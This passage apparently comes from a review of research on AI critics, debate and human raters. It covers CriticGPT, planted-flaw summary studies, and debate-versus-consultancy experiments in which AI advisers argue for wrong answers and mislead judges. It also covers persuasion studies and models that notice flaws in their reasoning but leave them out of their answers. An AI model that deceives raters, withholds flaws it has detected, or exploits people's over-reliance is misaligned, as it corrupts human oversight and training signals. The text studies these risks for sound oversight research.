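McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to better ratings and then to better models. They did not test the last step by comparing a model trained on ratings made with critiques to one trained on ratings made without them. They say the assumption might fail because critics can remove some human biases but may introduce new ones, and "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance."

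If one contractor wrongly marks down an answer, the mistake has little effect among thousands of ratings. A consistent error by the critic can skew many ratings, because the same critic writes critiques for all the contractors. If its critiques routinely fault short programs for lacking error handling, contractors may mark down short programs in general, and a reward model will learn to do the same. A model trained with that reward model might pad its code with needless checks, and raters using the same critic would approve.

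OpenAI said in its announcement that it was beginning to build models like CriticGPT into its rating process.

### Critics in code review and training, 2025–2026

By December 2025, OpenAI was widely using a code reviewer with a different design. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this reviewer, which was trained as part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT, which the post says "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The newer reviewer can explore the whole codebase and run the code, whereas most earlier AI reviewers saw little more than the changed lines. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 this access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, whereas adjusting the length of a critique cannot improve both together.

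Some trade-off remains, and for a reviewer that people have to read, Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss a few more bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They want each comment to have a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking each comment takes 10 minutes, and a false one wastes another 20. Comments are then worth making only if more than 37.5% of them are correct. If checking took 30 minutes, the threshold would be 62.5%.

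They apply the opposite policy to the automatic checks used while training a model to write code, where they allow more false alarms because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more. But they warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy such a check may learn overly cautious or stylised habits, much like the bias that McAleese and colleagues feared. They therefore train the human-facing reviewer as a separate task.

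Developers can also use a critic in training without any human rater. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs and learns from a second model, the verifier, that looks for errors in them. The developers found that the verifier could hallucinate errors, so they added "meta-verification", a check on the verifier's findings, which they say largely reduced the problem. This check serves the same purpose as step 5, but an AI model does it.

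Published figures on false alarms are hard to compare. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* reports that experienced engineers judged GPT-5-Codex's comments less likely to be incorrect or unimportant. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The share is 46% for code changes written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people. These shares don't measure how many comments are correct, because authors can ignore a correct comment about something minor or change sound code to satisfy a false one.

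Even experts struggle to tell which comments are false. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz said that the experienced engineers OpenAI had hired found it very hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. She had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong and then found, after an hour's work, that it was right. A contractor reviewing a "flawless" answer could make the same mistake and reject a sound critique, which would lower s.

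The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). The system it describes uses several AI agents to look for bugs and verify them before posting comments, and Anthropic says its engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the true rate could be higher because engineers may not notice or mark every false finding.

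Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured false alarms on programs known to be correct. They gave five models a task description and a program, and asked whether the program met the description. The models could not run the code. The table shows how often three of the models rejected correct programs from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems.

| Model | Yes or no only | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
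|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |

GPT-4o rejected far more correct programs when it also had to explain and repair any fault than when it answered only yes or no. It also accepted no buggy programs, down from 2.4%. This trade-off is poor for a set in which flaws are rare. Among 1,000 programs with 100 buggy ones, GPT-4o would flag about 98 buggy programs and 236 correct ones when answering only yes or no. With the longer instructions, it would flag all 100 buggy programs and 659 correct ones.

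When the five models had to give reasons, they claimed in nearly half of their false rejections that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, they relied on a requirement they had made up. These models are no longer the newest, and the reviewers from OpenAI and Anthropic have more ways to check their claims, so the results apply more to critics that only read an answer, as CriticGPT did, than to those reviewers. Jin and Chen propose testing both the original program and the model's "fixed" version to see whether the supposed fault makes any difference.

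Getting more critics to agree is a weaker safeguard. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 AI agents, some told to disprove the others' findings, unanimously endorsed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The supposed flaw would have let attackers exploit how the software handles padding in encrypted messages. A single test on the software showed that the flaw did not exist.

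## Summaries with planted flaws

The method behind CriticGPT goes back to an experiment that OpenAI published two years earlier. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find faults in short summaries, some with the help of AI critiques and some without. The writer had planted a flaw in a third of the summaries, so the researchers knew of a real fault that raters should find in them. No such fault was known in the "flawless" ChatGPT answers.

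### Three summaries, each judged with and without critiques

Each summary answered a question about one topic in a text, such as a character's disappearance in a story. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages (mostly news). For each question, a model wrote one summary. A labeler, a contractor OpenAI hired to write and rate text, wrote an honest summary and a misleading one with a serious flaw that would take readers a long time to notice.

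Six other labelers then judged the three summaries, so each summary had one reader with critiques and one without. None of them had seen the text before, but all could read it during the task. They wrote down every fault they could find, rated its severity from minor to critical, and scored the summary from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. They had no time limit. Their instructions were to take long enough to cover all possible faults at least 90% of the time, but to read only as much of the text as they needed.

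Labelers with help saw up to eight critiques, each with the model's own estimate of how helpful the critique was. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

The critic was the same model that had written the model summaries. OpenAI had trained it to imitate people's summaries and critiques, without reinforcement learning, so it had not learned to win approval from raters.

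Unlike in the five-step test, nobody selected summaries that had already earned high ratings, so regression to the mean can't explain a difference between the two groups. However, the labelers without critiques were also looking for flaws, which probably made them stricter than people giving ordinary ratings.

### More faults and lower ratings

Labelers with critiques found something to criticise in the model's summaries 78% of the time, compared with 54% for labelers without them. The average rating was 4.9 with critiques and 5.6 without. Labelers with critiques reported more faults at every level of severity, but most of the increase was in minor faults. The most common complaint was that a summary had left something out.

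Any summary leaves out most of the original text, so a critic can nearly always name something missing. The researchers also had the model critique every summary, even a perfect one. If labelers accepted such critiques without checking them, they would report more faults and give lower ratings even for sound summaries.

Saunders and colleagues raise this objection themselves. A valid critique of a poor summary and a misleading critique of a good one can both lead raters to find more faults and give lower ratings. The researchers used the planted flaws to tell the two apart.

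### Checking critiques against a known flaw

The check had four steps.

1. The writer of a misleading summary records the flaw they intended, usually just one.
2. Other labelers criticise the summary, with or without AI critiques.
3. The writer reads what they wrote and marks whether anyone found the intended flaw.
4. The writer also judges whether each of the other criticisms is valid.

If AI critiques only led labelers to invent problems, labelers with critiques would report more faults but wouldn't find more of the planted ones. The table shows the results for the misleading summaries, with standard errors where the paper gives them. The last row follows from the two rows above it.

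| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers who found the planted flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Labelers with critiques found the planted flaw 18 percentage points more often. The standard error is about 7 points, so the true gain is probably between 4 and 32 points. This is fairly good evidence that the critiques exposed real flaws.

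Labelers with critiques made more invalid criticisms than those without, even though the share of valid criticisms was nearly the same. For every 100 misleading summaries, labelers without critiques made about 85 criticisms, of which 23 were invalid. Those with critiques made about 135, of which 39 were invalid. That is about 34 more valid criticisms and 16 more invalid ones.

The evidence that critiques helped people find flaws nobody had planted is also weak. With critiques, labelers made 0.24 criticisms per summary that the writer counted as valid and novel, compared with 0.18 without them. That difference is smaller than its standard error.

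### What the planted flaws could not measure

Every misleading summary had a flaw and so deserved a lower rating. The check therefore gives an idea of *s*, the chance that raters downgrade a flawed output, but no estimate of *f*, the chance that they downgrade a sound one. The 71% doesn't apply to sound outputs either, because no flaw that people report in a sound summary can be real, however careful they are.

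The honest summaries do not supply the missing control, because nobody had established that they had no flaws. A labeler who wrote an honest summary could still have left out something important.

The person who judged whether critiques were valid had also written the flaw. They knew the text well, but had reason to think badly of the summary and might have accepted weak complaints about it. They might also have dismissed a good point because they had another flaw in mind. The critic was also trained on critiques by the same pool of contractors, so its critiques may have reflected their idea of what counts as a fault.

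Planted flaws may differ from those that training produces, and so may the bugs that contractors later inserted for CriticGPT. The labelers who wrote misleading summaries aimed for flaws that were clearly wrong once found. A model trained on human approval might instead learn to overstate its confidence or emphasize the wrong things, and a critic may be unable to point to a sentence in the text as proof.

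### Yafa's father, a ministry and a treasury

In one published example, the summaries answer a question about what happened to Yafa, a girl in a story, in the winter of 1990. In the honest summary, Israeli soldiers came to take her father, while in the misleading one they came to take her mother.

The labeler without critiques noticed the swap, marked it as a major error and rated the summary 5 out of 7. The critic also flagged it, writing that it was her father "who was taken away". The labeler with critiques adopted this comment and marked the error as critical, but gave the summary 7 out of 7, the rating for a perfect summary. The 7 was presumably a slip, but anyone comparing only the ratings would conclude that the critique had made a false summary more acceptable.

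Critiques made a clearer difference for a summary about the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs. Its writer had replaced "police service" with "judges", so that the ministry appeared to prevent offences by judges. The labeler without critiques complained about missing duties but overlooked the swap, while the labeler with critiques adopted a comment that identified it. Both gave the summary 5 out of 7, so the ratings don't show this benefit.

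Both labelers missed the flaw in a summary of the Isle of Man Treasury's responsibilities. The writer had removed a sentence saying that the division has almost 50 responsibilities, so the few in the summary looked like a full list. The labeler with critiques rated the summary 5 and the labeler without them rated it 6, but the lower rating was for a reason unrelated to the flaw.

The labeler without critiques gave the model's own summary of the same topic 7 out of 7. The labeler with critiques gave it 5, complaining that it did not say the Treasury was the government's finance department. The critic had given this comment a helpfulness score of only 0.17 out of 1. The stated reason was trivial, but the lower rating may still have been right, because the summary also left out most of the Treasury's responsibilities.

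These examples come from a random sample of ten cases where labelers had adopted at least one critique for each kind of summary, so they can't show how often such things happen.

### Unlimited time did not mean more time

Labelers without critiques missed 73% of the planted flaws, although they had no time limit. They seem to have stopped early. An earlier trial recorded how long labelers took and how many flaws they reported.

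| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Faults reported per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.8 | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.3 | 1.31 |

Extra time doesn't help people who think they have finished. A critique gives them a specific place to look, and in this trial critiques didn't make the task noticeably longer. To test the effect of extra time itself, researchers would have to make labelers use it, for example by requiring them to read the whole text.

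Labelers with critiques still missed 55% of the planted flaws, though the task was not especially hard. People need only about 10 minutes to evaluate one of these summaries, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). If flaws in approved outputs were as hard to find as these, labelers judging the outputs again with critiques would miss more than half of the flaws.

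### Choosing between two summaries

Saunders and colleagues had first tried critiques on a different task, in which labelers compared answers and picked the better one. This is closer to how developers collect ratings for RLHF. To decide who was right, the researchers used the combined verdict of five labelers who had worked without help.

Human-written critiques made labelers significantly more accurate by this standard, but model-written critiques produced only small gains that could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped the comparison task because detecting an effect required much more labeling, and switched to counting faults.

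The choice of reference answer may have hidden part of the benefit. If four of the five overlook a flaw and prefer the flawed summary, a labeler who notices the flaw because of a critique will count as wrong.

But the result could also mean that finding more faults doesn't help much with choosing. If a critic finds a minor omission in each of two summaries, labelers have two more faults to report but no better idea of which summary to prefer. In the later programming experiment, critiques of solutions didn't help contractors pick the correct one. That fits this explanation, although the programming problems were much harder.

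### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

A critic can help people find a flaw only if it can describe the flaw. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether their model recognised bad summaries that it could not criticise convincingly. They measured detection by asking the model whether a summary had any flaw and recording the probability it gave to "yes". They measured criticism by having the model write a critique, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how severe the flaw was.

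To compare the two abilities on one scale, they used each to choose between summaries.

1. The model writes two summaries of the same topic.
2. One method keeps the summary that the model considers less likely to have a flaw.
3. The other method keeps the summary with the less severe critique, treating an invalid critique as the least severe.
4. People judge the quality of the summaries that each method kept.

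When people compare the kept summaries with the model's usual output, summaries chosen at random would win 50% of the time and summaries chosen perfectly would win 75%, ignoring ties. Choosing by detection produced better summaries than choosing by critique, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. The researchers conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express in critiques.

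Saunders and colleagues mention another possible explanation for a gap between detection and criticism. A model might learn to recognise the style of a labeler whose summaries tend to have faults, and so predict that a summary is flawed without identifying what is wrong with it. The gap would then remain even if the model explained every specific flaw it had identified.

In the artificial tasks, detection did better on a logic puzzle, while criticism did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension questions. Criticism had an advantage because a person checked whether each critique was valid (a program did so in the artificial tasks). The model had no such help when it gave its yes-or-no answer in detection.

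In another test, the researchers paired honest summaries with misleading ones, so they knew the right choice without relying on people to find faults. They compared the model's yes-or-no judgment with a method based on the critique that the model rated most helpful. Having the model write more critiques improved the critique-based method, but it never became as accurate as the yes-or-no judgment.

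This gap limits which flaws a second judgement can reveal. If a critic classifies an output as probably flawed but its critique doesn't identify the flaw, raters have nothing specific to check and will probably approve the output again. Training on their ratings could then reinforce flaws that the critiques miss. Researchers could reduce this risk by having an expert check these outputs, even when the critiques are weak.

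Critiques may sometimes help people confirm flaws they could not have found themselves. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that nobody has discovered. People could not label the programs that contain it as flawed, so a model trained on their labels would not learn to avoid it. A critic might still describe the hole clearly enough for a person to verify it.

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look there for flaws that the answer omits. *MMPCBench* (2026) reports that across five models given flawed inputs, 46% of the problems identified in the reasoning were missing from the final response. In their reasoning, the models were similar at detecting errors, but they differed widely in how much they reported. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a model that noticed contradictory figures in a maths problem about yarn,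 chose an interpretation and answered without mentioning the contradiction.

Much the same happened with *ProReviewer* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers. It caught the planted error in 27% of 115 papers, more than the systems it was compared with, and some of the errors it didn't report were in its own review log. Such omissions should be easier to fix than the gap Saunders and colleagues measured, because the model has already written the flaw down. A rater with access to the reasoning or the log could read it there.

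### Later collections of known flaws

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides five datasets of questions with long solutions. Experts marked the specific errors in some solutions and confirmed that others were correct. The misleading summaries could not provide correct examples like these. Its tests score a model separately on whether it calls a solution flawed and whether it identifies the right error, so a model that rejects a solution for the wrong reason gets no credit for its explanation.

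Performance varied widely between models and datasets, and on some tasks experts did better than the best models then available. *FindTheFlaws* suggests using a model that does poorly on a dataset to judge a more capable model, which would imitate a person supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. However, some of the flaws in the datasets are artificial because people introduced them.

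Other projects have models plant the flaws, so they can produce many more. For *FLAWS* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated more than 13,000 errors in 623 scientific papers. The researchers asked for errors that undermine a paper's main claims, since errors from a fixed list of types may have little to do with its argument. In early trials, the models still sometimes produced only superficial or stylistic mistakes. Similar models may also find errors planted by a model more easily than mistakes made by scientists.

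For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. A reviewer who has only the altered paper can easily miss a deletion. The critic in Saunders and colleagues' study could compare each summary with the original text, which may be why it was so good at finding omissions.

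Pooling critics this way increases *s*, but Litvak did not measure false positives. If each system also raised its own false complaints, a rater would have to work through all of them to benefit from the 93 correct ones.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) adds a control for this. AI reviewers receive one clean copy and three altered copies of each of 30 papers, 15 on astrophysics and 15 on machine learning. Each altered copy has errors of up to four types, ranging from subtle to blatant. Researchers can use complaints about the clean copies to estimate how often a reviewer raises false alarms. But the clean copies may contain mistakes of their own, so somebody has to check the complaints before counting them as false.

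Researchers can also plant errors in the help that raters receive. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with the output of an AI judge of teaching videos. Experts recognised 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the judge's correct outputs. They seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21% where the judge was wrong and 17% where it was right.

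## Raters misled by the help they are given

We learn little from planted flaws about how often critiques lead raters to reject sound outputs. Two sets of experiments come closer to measuring this by giving people an adviser who is sometimes wrong and comparing their answers with the correct ones. In the older set, people hear arguments from someone who has read a story, then answer questions about it without reading it themselves. In the newer set, they check facts with help from an AI system.

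### Short arguments about a long story

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Freelance writers who had read the story argued for one of the answers in up to 500 characters and chose up to three supporting excerpts. They earned a bonus whenever a reader picked their answer, so a writer with the wrong answer had a reason to mislead.

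Then 194 online workers chose between the answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. They had only the story for some questions, the story and excerpts for others, and the story, excerpts and arguments for the rest. Workers were most accurate with the excerpts and no arguments, and least accurate with only the story. In a survey afterwards, a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments, but mistrust had no clear relation to accuracy.

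The writers had worked separately, so neither pointed out mistakes in the other's argument. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the same researchers added replies in which writers attacked the existing arguments, again with excerpts from the story. The researchers picked the 16 judges who had done best in a pilot, gave them up to five minutes for each judgment and allowed them to abstain.

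With excerpts alone, judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.5% incorrectly. When they also saw arguments and replies, they answered 72.2% correctly and 20.7% incorrectly. This difference could be due to chance, but the replies clearly brought no large benefit. After the researchers changed the payments to reward abstaining when in doubt, wrong answers fell to about 13%, with or without arguments.

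In both experiments, people could look at the story, if only briefly. Later researchers withheld it from the judges, who had to rely on what the advisers told them.

### One adviser or two

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debate with consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debate team, as both advisers and judges. In debate, two advisers who had read a story argued for opposite answers to a question about it and responded to each other. In consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Advisers could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge decided when to stop.

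The table shows how often judges chose the right answer. The 88% is an estimate from the other figures and assumes that exactly half the consultants argued for the right answer.

| Advisers | Debate | Consultancy, overall | Consultant right | Consultant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% | About 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 74% | 87% |

People who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's deception was poor enough for judges to detect, but that they could never quite rule it out when GPT-4 argued for the right answer.

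Judges also gave a probability for each answer, and their score for a question was

log<sub>2</sub>(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who answers 50% at the start and stops scores −1. A judge who gives the right answer a final probability of 5% scores −4.3 before any penalty for extra rounds. In consultancies with human advisers, judges were right 74% of the time but averaged −1.24, which is worse than if they had answered 50% at the start and stopped. The penalty for extra rounds explains up to about 0.2 of this. The rest is because judges who were wrong were often confident, and confident mistakes receive very low scores. In debates between people, judges averaged −0.89.

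In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get the dishonest consultant to reveal a crucial piece of evidence that an opponent could have quoted. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong answer, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence, and in about a third the judge had ended the debate too early for anyone to correct a mistake.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues obtained a similar result with AI advisers in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Here, too, consultants who argued for the wrong answer caused many of the judges' errors, and the judges' most common mistake was failing to get key quotes out of them.

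Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of more persuasive advisers, with AI models as judges. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a separate model rated most persuasive. In consultancy, this helped the wrong side more than the right side and the judge's accuracy fell, but in debate it helped the right side more and accuracy rose.

Choosing arguments for their persuasiveness resembles RLHF, which rewards outputs that win approval. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, because the person hears from only one unreliable expert and nobody contradicts it.

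### Newer studies and more persuasive models

Those experiments used fiction so that judges would have no opinions of their own. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instead used claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. In both groups, debate again led to more accurate judgments than consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the exchange, consultancy increased confidence by 20.0% and debate by 9.9%.

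In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models argued for true or false answers in conversation. When people were unsure, the models persuaded them of false answers as easily as true ones. False answers were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the true one. People gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of initial answers were both confident and right.

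A misleading critique can sway a rater in a second rating because the rater may have had no strong reason for approving the output the first time. For example, a rater may have approved a correct program after looking it over and seeing nothing wrong. If a critique then wrongly claims that the program fails on certain inputs, the rater may have little evidence against the claim.

AI models have also become much more persuasive since 2023, when GPT-4 lied unconvincingly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chat by text with a persuader, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to a chat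 about something unrelated, and AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers.

Much of the AI models' lead came from writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI model to messages of human length, written at human speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Long critiques full of specific claims may therefore be more persuasive than short ones, whether or not the claims are true.

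Policy opinions have no reference answer, so this experiment does not measure how often people accept a false claim. But developers cannot use GPT-4's 13% success rate to predict how raters will respond to a current model. The student debaters, who misled judges 40% of the time, may be a better guide to what a skilled adviser can do, and current models are more persuasive than even stronger debaters.

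### A critic as a one-sided adviser

A critic told to find fault with a sound answer has to argue for a false conclusion, like a consultant assigned the wrong answer, and the rater hears no reply. The instruction is enough to make the critique misleading, even if the critic doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Critics can mislead raters more than consultants mislead judges, because critics may be wrong far more often. Consultants are right half the time. If judges agree with 88% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, as they did with human advisers, about 69% of the consultants they agree with are right. Suppose a critic objects to all of 1,000 outputs, of which 100 have a real flaw. If raters respond in the same way, they accept 88 justified objections and 360 false ones, so only about 20% of the objections they accept are justified.

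Raters who can read the output and test it should do better than judges who have never seen the story, so these acceptance rates are probably too pessimistic. A critic that is allowed to say it has found nothing would also make fewer false objections. Even so, raters need to know how often the critic is wrong, because they will agree with it too quickly if they assume it is usually right.

The natural remedy is to add a reply in the answer's defence. Researchers could do this as follows.

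1. The critic names a flaw and quotes the part of the output where it occurs.
2. A second model argues that the flaw is absent or trivial, and quotes evidence for this.
3. The rater reads both, checks the evidence and decides.

For example, a critic might claim that a program crashes on an empty list. The defence could point to the line that handles empty lists, and the rater could check by running the program on an empty list.

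When the flaw is real, however, the defence supports the wrong conclusion and may persuade the rater not to make a justified downgrade. In the earlier example, critiques lead raters to downgrade 70 of 100 flawed outputs and 90 of 900 sound ones. Suppose that adding a defence reduces these numbers to 60 and 36. Raters would miss 10 more real flaws but avoid 54 false downgrades, and the share of downgrades that are justified would rise from 44% to 63%. If the defence instead reduced the numbers to 20 and 80, the study would be worse off, because raters would miss 50 more real flaws and avoid only 10 false downgrades.

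The debate experiments give some reason to expect a defence to help, but none of them added one to critiques of answers that people had already approved. Debate improved accuracy when judges could not read the story and an opponent could supply the quotes that one adviser had left out. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from replies when judges could consult the story themselves. A defence may therefore help most when raters cannot easily look for the relevant evidence themselves.

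### Ten groups of fact-checkers

In the consultancy experiments, the researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied an AI adviser that is meant to give correct answers but sometimes fails. They built a system that checks whether a sentence is true, and gave different parts of its output to different groups of people.

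The sentences came from answers Google's chatbot gave to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was the reference answer. The AI system split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what the quotes implied and gave a verdict. It did this up to 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached the most common verdict.

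On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the system was right 87.7% of the time and unaided people 75.1%. Jain and colleagues focused mainly on 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 62% or less. On these it was right only about 60% of the time, and unaided people did better. Human judgment would be most useful on these sentences if people could use the system's research without copying its mistakes.

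The raters were crowd workers from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They completed a tutorial and a short quiz, and could search the web for themselves. There were about 72 raters in each of ten groups. One group worked without help, and the others saw some combination of the following:

- the system's search results
- evidence, meaning exact quotes from web pages with links to them
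- its reasoning about each claim
- its verdict
- its confidence in the verdict

One group saw a form of debate, in which one report argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not.

The table shows how often raters agreed with the reference answer on the 280 sentences. The 45% is an estimate based on the other published figures.

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
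|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing reports | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Only search results with evidence improved overall accuracy by more than chance could explain. The report with reasoning and a verdict helped more when the AI was right, but it greatly reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so someone looking only at overall accuracy would conclude the report made little difference.

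On sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided raters were right 61.5% of the time, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right only about 45% of the time. Seeing the reasoning and verdict therefore turned at least a quarter of otherwise correct judgments on these sentences into wrong ones. Most of the raters who were wrong after seeing them had presumably followed the AI, though a few were counted as wrong because they said they could not decide.

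Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. They had tried to prevent it by telling raters in the tutorial that the system made mistakes, putting a warning at the top of each report and labelling every verdict as possibly incorrect. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still over-relied on the AI.

On the sentences that the AI got wrong, raters were less accurate when they saw the AI's verdict than when they had no help. The drop was statistically significant only when they also saw the AI's confidence. Raters saw labels such as "low (65%)" on these sentences, so advice can mislead people even when it is marked as uncertain.

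Giving raters two opposing reports did not cause over-reliance, but it didn't help them when the AI was right either. Jain and colleagues think raters may have ignored the reports, since together they were twice as long as any other form of help, and the system had not learned to argue for an assigned answer. Adding a second argument may therefore do little if raters lack the time or inclination to work through both.

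The study's published accuracy figures do not directly give a rate of false downgrades, because they combine two kinds of error. In some cases the AI called an accurate sentence inaccurate, which is like giving raters a false critique of a sound output. In others it called an inaccurate sentence accurate, which is like giving them a misleading defence of a flawed output.

### Evidence and verdicts

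An example from the study shows why evidence and verdicts affect raters differently. The claim to check was that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. The AI's evidence included one web page saying that adults need 40 mg a day and another saying that 100 g of raw strawberries contain 58.8 mg. Raters can compare these numbers and open the links, but they cannot check the report's verdict of "Accurate", given with 95% confidence, and can only decide whether to trust it.

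The AI's explanation falls in between. It cites the quotes, so a rater could in principle check every step, but reading a finished argument takes less effort than building one. Earlier research reviewed by Jain and colleagues suggests that people defer to an AI more when its explanation is hard to follow and less when it is easy to check. In that research, explanations and confidence scores did not reliably reduce over-reliance, and explanations increased it in some experiments.

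Similarly, in the 2022 story experiments, excerpts from the story made workers more accurate, but adding arguments to the excerpts did not improve their accuracy further.

Genuine quotes can still mislead if the adviser chooses them and the rater has nowhere else to look. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% compared with 3.5%) and every quote was real, but consultants who argued for the wrong answer left out the passages that would have exposed them. The fact-checkers who saw only evidence were better protected, because they could run their own searches and were not shown a verdict that the quotes were supposed to prove.

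Researchers who use critiques in a second rating could have the critic provide something raters can check, such as an input on which a program supposedly fails, or the sentence in the original text that a summary contradicts. They could leave out how severe the critic thinks the flaw is and how confident the critic is. They could also ask raters for a verdict before showing them the critique. According to the research reviewed by Jain and colleagues, people who make their own decision first rely less on the AI's decision.

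A critic cannot prove some flaws, such as misleading emphasis, by pointing to a single sentence. It has to argue that they are there, and raters have to decide how far to trust that argument.

Hiding the verdict also has a drawback when the AI is usually right. If the accuracies in the table held for other sentences, the full report would help raters more than evidence alone whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. On the 280 difficult sentences, it was right only 60% of the time. A critic that looks for flaws in outputs people have already approved may be right much less often.

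People may have little to add when the AI is usually right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and that combining human and AI judgments improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People can correct the AI only on those 8.9% of items. A persuasive AI verdict does harm on the same items, because it can lead people to give up the right answer.

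Jain and colleagues made better use of raters by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and asking people about the rest. This raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% with the majority verdict of unaided raters, and to 91.3% when the raters saw evidence. The gain depends on the AI tending to be less confident when it is wrong.

### More practice, more pay and more expertise

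Developers could object that crowd workers are easier to mislead than trained raters or experts. The DeepMind team tested part of this claim by repeating the experiment with the same pool of workers after they had more practice.

With practice, the workers' unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. But search results with evidence no longer made a clear difference, and the full report, including the AI's confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. The workers had still not learned when to disregard the AI. Because they were now right more often on their own, following it could turn more of their correct answers into wrong ones.

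Paying raters more for accuracy did not stop the AI's help from misleading them either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus.

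Collecting several ratings of each output makes the result less accurate if most raters make the same mistake. Suppose five people rate a sentence independently and the majority decides. If each has a 61.5% chance of being right, the majority is right about 71% of the time. If a misleading report lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority is right only about 41% of the time. The figures would differ in practice because real sentences vary in difficulty.

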